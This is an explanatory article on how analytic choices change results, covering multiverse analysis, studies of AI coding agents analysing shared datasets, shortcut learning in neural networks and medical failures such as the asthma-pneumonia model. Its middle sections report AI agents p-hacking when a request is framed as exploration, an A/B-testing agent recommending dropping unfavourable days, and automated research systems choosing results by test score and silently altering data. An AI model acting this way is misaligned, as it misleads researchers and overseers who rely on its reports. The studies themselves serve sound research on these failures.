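A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices on the same data and reports all the results. Researchers call a choice with two or more defensible options a fork, and one complete path through the forks a specification. They often sort the estimates from lowest to highest and mark the choices behind each one underneath to show which forks change the result.

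The share of specifications that agree is not the probability that a finding is true, because the specifications reuse the same data and the share depends on which options the analyst includes. If one of the two options at a single fork is a mistake, half of the 108 hospital pipelines contain that mistake. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's warning that a multiverse without careful selection can become an analytic "black hole".

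Before AI agents, researchers measured how much analysts' choices affect results by giving many teams the same data. In 2018, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a significant effect, and the odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. In 2022, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The analytic choices the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance. In a third study, with 164 finance teams, the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. That study involved 343 researchers and took about 27 person-years of work.

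### AI agents with the same data

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use a language model to write and run code over many steps, and can search a dataset in minutes. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent checked every pair of columns and reported its strongest finding, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (correlation −0.23, p = 0.019). This is weak evidence after such a search, because 36 comparisons of unrelated columns have an even chance of producing at least one p-value that low, and nine columns are enough to form 36 pairs.

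In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three more specific questions: the red-card question, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B. Every agent working on a question had to estimate the same quantity, but chose its own cleaning steps, control variables and statistical model.

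A separate auditor, also running Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each run's transcript and rejected runs with invented results or serious errors. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Estimates from the valid runs still differed. On television news, they ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and how the agent combined data from different elections.

Gao and Xiao (2026) found a different kind of disagreement in an experiment they first reported in March in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* and developed further in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6) ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the US stock market. The agents tested six hypotheses about trends in the market, the same kind of task that the 164 finance teams did. The experiment cost $1,558, about $10 per agent,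 and took 25 hours.

The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance, and within each group the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Dollar volume includes the share price, so the two groups were answering different questions, and a more precise hypothesis would have removed most of the disagreement. The disagreement about market efficiency is harder to resolve. Among agents that measured efficiency by autocorrelation, those that ignored the sign found a median trend of +1.6% a year, while those that kept it found −0.6%.

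Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports, so their agreement is poor evidence that the shared method is right.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the immigration question with newer models. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the 73 human teams. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, Codex produced 18, and the human teams averaged 16 each. In all three groups, most of the 95% confidence intervals included zero, so the agents' results broadly matched the human teams' finding of no clear effect.

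The agents explored some forks less widely than people did. Both rarely included Eastern Europe or used all the available countries, and half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier study. Two Codex specifications typically shared 70% of the choices that appeared in either, compared with about 45% for two human specifications. Gao and Xiao also found that their agents did not try some of the human teams' methods, and that Sonnet and Opus each had stable preferences for particular measures. Running more copies of one model therefore shows that model's habits more precisely, but may never reveal a fork that it overlooks.

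### When the request favours an answer

Bertran and colleagues also varied how they described the task to the agent. One version called the hypothesis implausible, one took no position, and one called it plausible. The other two encouraged the agent to look for supporting results, one more strongly than the other. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most encouraging version than with the most sceptical, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

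The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the first three descriptions and 53% to 57% under the two that encouraged a search. These rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. An auditor that reads runs one at a time also can't detect whether a researcher started ten runs and kept only one.

Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar contrast between holding a belief and searching for support. When they told the agents to adopt an anti-immigration view, the number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, differences that could easily be due to chance. When they told the agents to favour results that fitted the hypothesis, the number rose from 2 to 18 for Claude Code but only from 3 to 5 for Codex, so the effect depends heavily on the agent.

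Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The hypothesis predicts a negative effect, and the average share of significantly negative estimates in a run rose only from 19% to 26%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A rule might require four of six outcomes to show a significant negative effect before the agent can claim support. Claude Code left out an explicit rule in 9 of its 20 plans under the neutral request and in 12 under the slanted one.

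Missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation. Under the neutral request, both supporting verdicts came from runs without a rule, so none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the slanted request, at most 12 of the 18 supporting verdicts came from runs without a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Some of those rules were probably easier to satisfy, because three runs loosened their criteria and fewer plans used demanding rules that count significant outcomes.

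A researcher can get a similar result without slanting the request. If 10% of runs with a neutral prompt support a hypothesis, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A researcher who publishes only that run can still attach its complete code and neutral prompt.

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) examined 640 sessions. The models refused explicit requests to p-hack but complied when the same request was framed as legitimate exploration, according to the research group's summary in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*. One member of the group is now testing whether agents behave differently when told that reviewers will read their reasoning.

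The problem also occurs in commercial work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff interpret A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. The language model decides which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every number it reports. Even so, in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Users also occasionally got it to search for a period with a significant result or for reasons to exclude a particular day. The error lay in choosing which numbers to report, so the numbers themselves could all be correct.

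Daley and colleagues do not say how often this happened or name the model. They explain that the risk has grown because a search that once took an analyst hours now takes seconds. If a test with no real effect runs for 28 days, and the days are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of its four separate weeks gives a false alarm. Searching every seven-day window means checking 18 more windows. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and tests extended after someone looked at the results. Under the audit, staff can explore freely when looking for a fault, but decisions to launch a product must follow criteria fixed before the test.

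### Publishing the whole multiverse

When pipelines are easy to run, researchers can easily search among them, but they can also run every reasonable one and publish all the results. Jessica (2026) remarks in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that anyone can now turn a paper into a multiverse analysis by asking Claude Code to replicate it and add variations.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao built a more controlled version. One agent lists the decision points in a published paper's analysis, and a second rejects invalid options and chooses the appropriate significance test before anyone has seen an estimate. A third agent runs all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the third's work. Fixing the options first matters because an agent that knew the results could reject options that gave inconvenient ones.

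Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten studies from a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars per study, and produced 1,755 estimates. The agents first reproduced every paper's original results. The table shows five of the ten papers, which Gao and Xiao identify only by letter.

| Paper | Valid specifications with the published direction | Valid specifications that are also significant | Decisive choice |
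|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Which control variables to include |
| C | 95% | 3% | Whether rows from one assigned group count as independent |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether the comparison group includes cases already treated |
| H | 77% | 0% | Whether the significance test follows the actual random assignment |
| J | 93% | 47% | Whether a placebo test on earlier data finds an effect |

Results usually kept their direction across the valid specifications but often lost significance. In seven of the ten papers, the published result was significant in 30% or fewer of these specifications. Two other papers each had a pair of results, the stronger of which was significant in 78% of specifications in one paper and 67% in the other. Five papers described their findings as robust in ways that their own data did not support.

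A finding with a low percentage may still be true, because some valid specifications use the data less efficiently and can miss a real effect. The percentages also depend on which options the second agent accepts as valid. In three papers it rejected the choice behind the headline result, and an expert might disagree with its decisions. Gao and Xiao therefore present the method as an aid to human experts, who decide what a sensitive result means.

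A list of forks can also be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues note that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices using a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. ForkSCOPE, which reuses those runs, builds the list from the agents' code instead. A language model extracts each decision and the code that implements it, merges decisions that differ only in wording, and groups mutually exclusive options into forks. A person settles the doubtful cases. The software also flags silent decisions, which appear in the code but not in the written report. Its viewer hides how each option would change the result, so reviewers can't favour the options that give the answer they want.

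Human researchers also often make decisions that they don't report. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the earlier immigration study. With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but each matched about 1% or fewer exactly. Much of the difference came from preprocessing that the paper did not describe. For example, the income column in one survey used 999,996 for people who had not answered. Different reasonable ways of handling such details changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people per outcome.

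Written reports are an even weaker guide when a system automates the whole research process. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial classification task that could not have appeared in the models' training data. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose which experiments to report partly by their test scores, favouring high scorers even when their training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes created new datasets or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in the papers they wrote.

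Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect faults like these. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require both for automated research, and Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts too. These records show the choices made within a run, but readers also need to know how many other runs the researcher started.

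## Why a trained model relies on an artefact

A false relationship that survives preprocessing reaches the model as ordinary numbers. Training adjusts the model's weights only to reduce its error in predicting the labels of the training examples. An artefact that predicts those labels well therefore gets a large weight, whether or not it has anything to do with the task.

Suppose a model must separate tumour samples, labelled +1, from equally common healthy samples, labelled −1. The genuine feature is a protein level, scaled to equal the label plus bell-curve noise with a variance of 1. The artefact is image brightness. The laboratory processed tumour and healthy samples with different software settings, so brightness equals the label plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25.

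The best linear rule weights each feature by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives 1 for protein and 1/0.25 = 4 for brightness. For a tumour, the score (protein + 4 × brightness) averages 1 + 4 = 5, and its variance is 1 + 4² × 0.25 = 5. The rule is right when the score falls on the correct side of zero, so its accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = 98.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve to the left of the point z standard deviations above its average. A rule that uses protein alone has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%.

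The table shows how the trained rule performs when the link between brightness and the label changes. Protein is as informative as before, so a rule that used only protein would score 84.1% in every row.

| Brightness in new samples | Average score for a tumour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the label as in training | 5 | 98.7% |
| Noise around zero | 1 | 67.3% |
| +1 or −1 at random, plus the same noise | 5 or −3 | 53.9% |
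| Linked to the opposite label | −3 | 9.0% |

The model gives protein, the genuine feature, so little weight because protein reduces the error only slightly once the model uses brightness. A model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 1. Protein alone can reduce this to 0.5, and brightness alone can reduce it to 0.2. Adding protein to a model that already uses brightness only reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.17.

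A model relies less on an artefact when the training data contain exceptions to it. If brightness points to the wrong class in 10% of the training samples, minimising squared error gives brightness 1.3 times the weight of the genuine feature, instead of 4 times. When brightness then points to the wrong class in every test sample, accuracy is 40% instead of 9%.

### Redundant features and simple features

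Brightness improves the rule because it contains information about the label that protein lacks. A model can also come to rely on a feature that adds no information. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied labels that depend only on a core feature, such as a boat in the foreground of a picture. The blue background is only correlated with the boat. They measured reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated foreground and checking whether the model's output still followed the original label.

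With ample data and no penalty on the weights, linear regression barely relied on the artefact. A ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the error, made the model rely on it. The extreme case of two identical columns shows why. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5, but their squares add up to 1 rather than 0.5, so the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over both columns.

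Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that explains one way this happens. Suppose two features both identify the class perfectly. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second is 0 in one class and either +1 or −1 in the other. Early in training, each example changes a feature's weight roughly in proportion to the label times the feature. This product is always +1 for the first feature, so every example changes the weight in the same direction. For the second, it is 0, +1 or −1, so the changes largely cancel out.

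A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage*, networks often learn shortcuts early in training, which delays learning the core features. Traces of the shortcut remain in the network even after it has learned the core features.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In experiments that varied the two independently, deep networks departed from the statistically best classifier and could favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this bias appears in a network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units but not in a linear network. The linear rule in the tumour example favours brightness because it is the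 better predictor, but a deep network might favour brightness even if it were the worse one.

In practice the two properties are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the more a shortcut correlated with the true label, the more available it became to the model.

### Does a larger model rely on shortcuts more?

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models could make more errors on examples where a shortcut fails. It tested this on two image datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender because few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to separate water birds from land birds, and the shortcut is the background because most water birds appear on water and most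 land birds on land. The paper measured the worst-group error, which is the highest error for any combination of label and shortcut, such as blond men.

They also reweighted the training data so that each combination counted equally. In the tumour example, this would remove the correlation between brightness and the label, and the best linear rule would ignore brightness. Reweighting worked for small models, but worst-group error was much higher in models large enough to fit every training example. On CelebA, it rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to above 60% for these large ones. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the large ones. Average error fell with size on both datasets. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

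Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to memorisation. A large model can fit every example by learning a general rule and memorising the exceptions, and training seems to favour rules that leave fewer exceptions. For example, in a set of 1,000 tumour and healthy samples, brightness might point to the wrong class in 100. A rule based on protein alone would misclassify about 159 samples, and one based on brightness alone about 118, so the brightness rule leaves fewer samples to memorise. Reweighting does not prevent this, because a model that fits every sample has no errors left to weight. In simulations, increasing model size no longer did harm when the shortcut was replaced with noise.

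Later experiments show that this does not always hold. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) took networks pretrained on large general datasets, with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, and trained them further on four tasks. When the classes were suitably balanced, larger networks generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among those that fitted all the training data and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better or did worse.

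The right way to balance classes depends on the data. Waterbirds contains over three times as many land birds as water birds. Deleting land birds until the numbers match also deletes most of the few land birds pictured on water, which are the examples that contradict the shortcut. In CelebA, few of the blond people are men, but people without blond hair include similar numbers of men and women, so deleting some of them does not remove scarce counterexamples. When LaBonte and colleagues instead repeated the blond examples and deliberately trained for longer than usual, worst-group accuracy collapsed, probably because the networks memorised the few blond men. Stopping earlier appears to reduce the problem.

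Bombari and Mondelli partly explain why a network's size can matter. They proved that a simple kind of network with many more parameters than examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if nobody added a penalty to the network. The network can therefore learn to rely on redundant backgrounds. But once the network is very large, adding parameters doesn't change this built-in penalty, so the penalty can't explain an error that keeps rising with size.

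### Image compression

Differences in file format can give a model a shortcut. GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated pictures, stores its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated images as PNG files. JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less precisely, which leaves traces, whereas PNG preserves every pixel. A detector can therefore separate real from fake by detecting these traces. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage do learn from compression and from image size. Removing both differences made the detectors much more robust to compression and substantially changed how well they recognised images from other generators.

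The formats can also distort the evaluation of detectors that were never trained on the dataset. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that strong compression raised one detector's AUC by 0.022. The real images were already JPEGs, so compression harmed them less than the fakes. When the researchers first saved every image as a JPEG at the same high quality, the increase shrank to 0.011, and almost all of it came from a single generator whose small images had been enlarged. Compression lowered the AUC of a second version of the detector from 0.835 to 0.775, as one would expect.

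### Low-frequency shortcuts

An image, like a time series, is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes such as shading, and high-frequency waves describe fine texture. Şirin and colleagues tested which frequencies networks use for tasks that depend on texture, such as classifying tissue, fabrics and types of ground. They removed progressively more of the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, and trained a network from scratch each time. In a separate test, they removed one frequency band at a time from the test images to see how much accuracy depended on each band.

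The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, although higher ones were more informative. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on images from the same source and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, which mainly changes the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%. Şirin and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose how much to remove, which could exaggerate the benefit, but a separate test set showed similar results.

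Removing low frequencies does not always help. On galaxy and satellite pictures, where overall shape also matters, it lowered accuracy by about 1% on undistorted images but raised it by 3% to 7% on distorted ones. A network that relies on fine texture can also become more vulnerable to blur.

Shrinking the images, a routine preprocessing step, strengthened the shortcut. Reducing pictures of the ground from 224 to 56 pixels a side raised the lowest frequency's contribution to accuracy from 28% to 47%. For pictures of tissue, it rose from 24% to 35%. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so, like a moving average, it weakens high frequencies more than low ones.

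Large pretrained models differed in how much they relied on low frequencies. When the lowest few frequencies were removed, DinoV3, with 840 million parameters, kept its accuracy, but CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, lost accuracy sharply.

### Selecting a training subset

To save computing time, developers sometimes train on a small part of a dataset, chosen to preserve accuracy. They often choose examples by scoring how hard each one is for a preliminary model. In the tumour example with 10% exceptions, the 1-to-1.3 rule misclassifies about 60% of the exceptions but only 3% of the other samples. Keeping only the easiest samples would therefore discard most of the exceptions and move the weights back towards 1 to 4.

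*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten datasets with known shortcuts, using five ways to score examples and several ways to select them. One score, EL2N, measures how far a preliminary model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data, selected at random or by EL2N.

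| Dataset | Shortcut | Random | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
| UrbanCars | Background | 44.8% | 15.6% | 52.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a social group | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

Selecting easy examples usually strengthened the shortcut, but on CelebA it weakened it. Selecting hard examples did not reliably fix the problem, partly because they can include mislabelled and highly unusual cases. Very small subsets of hard examples often gave poor results even though they had the weakest correlation between shortcut and label. At that size, easy examples gave better average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was lower than with random selection. Selecting examples by their distance from the centre of a group of similar examples changed the strength of the shortcut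 much less.

### Units and whitening

Even the choice of units can change how much a model relies on an artefact. In the tumour example, changing the brightness scale neither adds nor removes information, and without a penalty on the weights the predictions stay the same. With a penalty, a feature recorded in large numbers has an advantage because it needs only a small weight. The table uses the original data without exceptions and a ridge penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights, and it gives the weights in the original units.

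| Brightness values multiplied by | Protein weight : brightness weight | Accuracy, link intact | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 : 0.08 | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| 1 | 1 : 1.6 | 97.9% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 1 : 6.9 | 98.6% | 5.0% |

Whitening removes this dependence on units. It centres the data, computes the principal components and divides each component's scores by their standard deviation. The resulting components are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Standardisation, which is more common, gives each original column a variance of 1 but does not remove correlations between columns.

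Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, applied whitening to the output of trained networks. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes as its inputs the numbers a trained network computes for each example. If component k has a variance of μₖ and its whitened version has a weight of vₖ, an ordinary penalty on the probe's original weights equals

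Σ vₖ² / μₖ.

Using a component with a large variance therefore adds little to the penalty, and shortcuts often lie along such components. Whitening the data first changes the penalty to Σ vₖ², which weights all components equally.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and 23.6 points over standardisation. Standardising therefore lowered it by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the shortcut is a negation such as "not". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in their sense, and that the task may sometimes require it.

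In the tumour example too, whitening does not distinguish an artefact from a genuine feature. After whitening, the penalty shrinks all components equally, and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 4 whatever the units. Whitening therefore reduces reliance on brightness if its values were five times as large, but increases it if they were in the original units, where the penalty had held the ratio to 1 to 1.6. It also enlarges components that contain mostly noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances to limit this effect.

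### When it is rational to use a non-causal feature

One objection is that a model should use any feature that improves its predictions, even a non-causal one, as in Bell and Wang's example of moonlight and the tides. Bombari and Mondelli support this objection mathematically. They show that when there is enough data and the core features are on an equal footing, the penalty that minimises error on new data from the same source lies in a range where the model relies on the background and a larger penalty would increase that reliance. When they partly whitened the backgrounds in pictures of boats and trucks, the model relied on the backgrounds less but made larger errors on ordinary test pictures.

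The objection holds for a model that makes the best use of its inputs, but trained networks do not always do so. In Şirin and colleagues' experiments, removing the low frequencies improved accuracy even on images from the same source. A network's reliance on a feature is therefore not evidence that the feature is worth using.

The objection holds only if the probability of each label given the inputs is about the same at deployment as in training. In the tumour example, suppose the link between brightness and the label holds in some new samples and reverses in the rest. The rule with weights of 1 and 4 is more accurate overall than protein alone only if the link holds in at least 84% of the samples. Even then, the rule is only 9% accurate on samples where the link reverses, so the objection also requires that the user judge the rule by its average accuracy. Finally, the user must want to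 predict the outcome rather than change it, because adjusting the brightness of an image does not cure the patient.

These conditions rule out chance correlations because they don't exist in the population. They allow a non-causal correlation as long as its common cause keeps working in the same way. A processing artefact can meet them only if new data go through the same processing, which people can change. For example, a detector that treats PNG files as fake misses a fake that someone has saved as a JPEG. In the tumour example, the software settings depended on the diagnosis, so the laboratory would have to know whether a new sample was a tumour before it could produce the brightness that the model relies on.

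## When the learned relationship is unsafe

Knowing that a model relies on an artefact such as image brightness is not enough to tell whether the model is dangerous. That also depends on where people use it and what they do with its output. An unsafe relationship is one that a model has learned and that leads to harm when someone acts on the output. The argument that a relationship is unsafe has four premises:

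1. The model relies on the relationship.
2. The relationship fails or misleads in the cases where people use the model.
3. Someone acts on the output.
4. The action does harm that would not have happened otherwise.

If any of these is false, the relationship does no harm. The table gives an invented example of a harmless artefact for each.

| What prevents the harm | Example |
|---|---|
| The model does not rely on the artefact | Tumour images are brighter than healthy ones, but the model uses only the protein level |
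| The relationship holds in use | A detector treats every PNG file as fake, and on this website every PNG file is fake |
| Nobody acts on the output | A hospital runs the tumour model for a year without showing anyone the results |
| The action is harmless | A phone mistakes compression traces for fog and puts a few holiday photos in the wrong album |

The premises also give a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose a hospital uses a model on 10,000 patients, and the relationship makes its output wrong for 10% of them. If the wrong output changes a doctor's decision in half of those cases, and a fifth of the changed decisions harm the patient, the model harms 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 people. The calculation is the same whether the relationship is an artefact or a real correlation, so a real correlation can do just as much harm. Artefacts are a particular worry because a change in processing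 can break them.

A model may not rely on a correlation even when it is perfect in the training data. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, trained two networks to distinguish breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one. They chose or altered the training and validation images so that one irrelevant property always matched the label, then tested the networks on patients for whom it did not.

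| Property matched to the label | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on unbiased test images |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image flipped vertically or not | 100% | 52% |

Matching the label to the type of surgery did the networks little harm, presumably because a scan shows little about which operation a doctor will choose. The networks relied almost entirely on the flip and the magnet. Flipping images is a routine way to get more training examples, but here it became a processing artefact because the researchers flipped images according to their label. The magnet's effect is invisible to the human eye, but it made the networks almost useless on unbiased images.

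### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. One method produced readable rules. One of these rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

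Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to guide admissions could have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

The records did not show why these patients survived. Caruana and colleagues later analysed one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients. Its 46 inputs describe each patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, but not the treatment. A model trained on this data estimates the risk of death under the care patients usually receive, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if that person stays at home.

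A hypothetical example shows why testing does not expose the problem. Suppose 99 of 900 patients without asthma die. Of 100 patients with asthma, 5 die after intensive care, but 25 would have died at home. The model predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma, and this is accurate for new patients at the same hospital because they also receive intensive care. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, 20 more of every 100 patients with asthma die.

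The more dangerous model can have the higher test score. In this example, the AUC is 0.50 for a model that ignores asthma, 0.53 for one that treats it as a sign of low risk, and 0.47 for one that treats it as a sign of high risk, as the admission decision requires. A larger test set would only make this misleading ranking more certain.

The most accurate of the five models that Caruana and colleagues compared had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it too had learned that asthma lowers risk. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary medical model trained on a million patients, with a test AUC of 0.95. He argued that it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

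The model correctly predicts that patients with asthma are at low risk as long as they still receive intensive care. If a hospital uses that prediction to withhold the care, it removes the reason for their low risk and makes the prediction wrong.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, such as a link between pregnancy and lower risk that arises because pregnant women also receive more intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead because anyone can read and change its weight for asthma.

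On one of the project's datasets, logistic regression, the safer choice, had an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network, so it ranked many patients less accurately. Some low-risk patients would have stayed in hospital unnecessarily, and some high-risk patients might have gone home.

Inspecting a readable model is not enough to identify every dangerous pattern in it. Caruana and colleagues' model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but could not confirm it from the data. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not solve the problem, because the model could learn the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

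Coding missing values as zero created another risk. About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. The pattern is useful while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. But if a slow laboratory leaves a very ill patient's result missing, the zero makes the patient look healthier.

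### A fetal head in the wrong shape

Preprocessing can also make a sound relationship fail once the model is in use, even if the training data contain no artefact. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a small network to outline the fetal head in ultrasound images from hospital machines, then applied it to images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Cheap probes could bring ultrasound to places without hospital equipment, where doctors would use head circumference to estimate fetal age.

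The network's input is landscape, but the handheld images are portrait. Resizing them directly to fit squashes the head to less than half its proper length in one direction. Letterboxing keeps the head's shape by shrinking the whole image evenly and filling the empty space with zeros. A two-pass method first locates the head in a letterboxed image, then crops the original around it and runs the network again. The table shows the average error for 200 hospital images and for 18 handheld images, which the researchers compared with hospital measurements made on the same day.

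| Images and method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Hospital images | 2.34 mm |
| Handheld images, resized directly | 49.45 mm |
| Handheld images, letterboxed | 16.59 mm |
| Handheld images, two-pass method | 16.12 mm |

With direct resizing, which squashed the images, the network under-measured every head, by 16% of the average circumference. The researchers reversed the squashing before measuring the outlines, so the error came from the network, which had not been trained on heads of that shape. An error this large could make a fetus look several weeks younger than it is and mislead doctors about when to induce labour or give drugs that help the lungs mature.

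Testing on the hospital images could not have revealed the error. Those images had the proportions the network expected, so direct resizing and letterboxing produced the same input.

Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap in error between the devices to preprocessing, but the share appears larger from their figures. With direct resizing, the handheld error was 47.1 mm higher than the hospital error. The two-pass method removed 33.3 mm of that gap, about 70%. The remaining error was still 6.9 times the error on hospital images.

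Part of the remaining difference came from the comparison itself. When the researchers manually traced the heads on the handheld images, the network differed from the tracings by only 10.48 mm. For ten patients, they also had the sonographer's measurement of the handheld image, which differed from the hospital record by 14.38 mm on average, more than the network did. These figures are rough because they come from only 18 patients, all from one clinic.

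Other medical networks are also sensitive to small changes in how the data are prepared. *The LUMirage* (Jena, Chaudhari and Gee, 2025) re-evaluated networks that align brain scans with one another and found that even leaving in the blank padding around the original images could affect the results. Preprocessing can also affect the evaluation itself. In one comparison, resampling the anatomical labels differently lowered a network's score by about 10 points out of 100.

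### MRI images made from processed data

An MRI scanner measures the long and short waves that add up to a picture. Measuring fewer waves makes the scan faster, but a reconstruction algorithm then has to estimate the picture from an incomplete set.

Developers of these algorithms need raw measurements, but these are scarce, so many download finished images instead. They calculate the waves from each image, hide some of them and test how well the algorithm restores the image. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed that earlier processing of the images can make this test much too easy.

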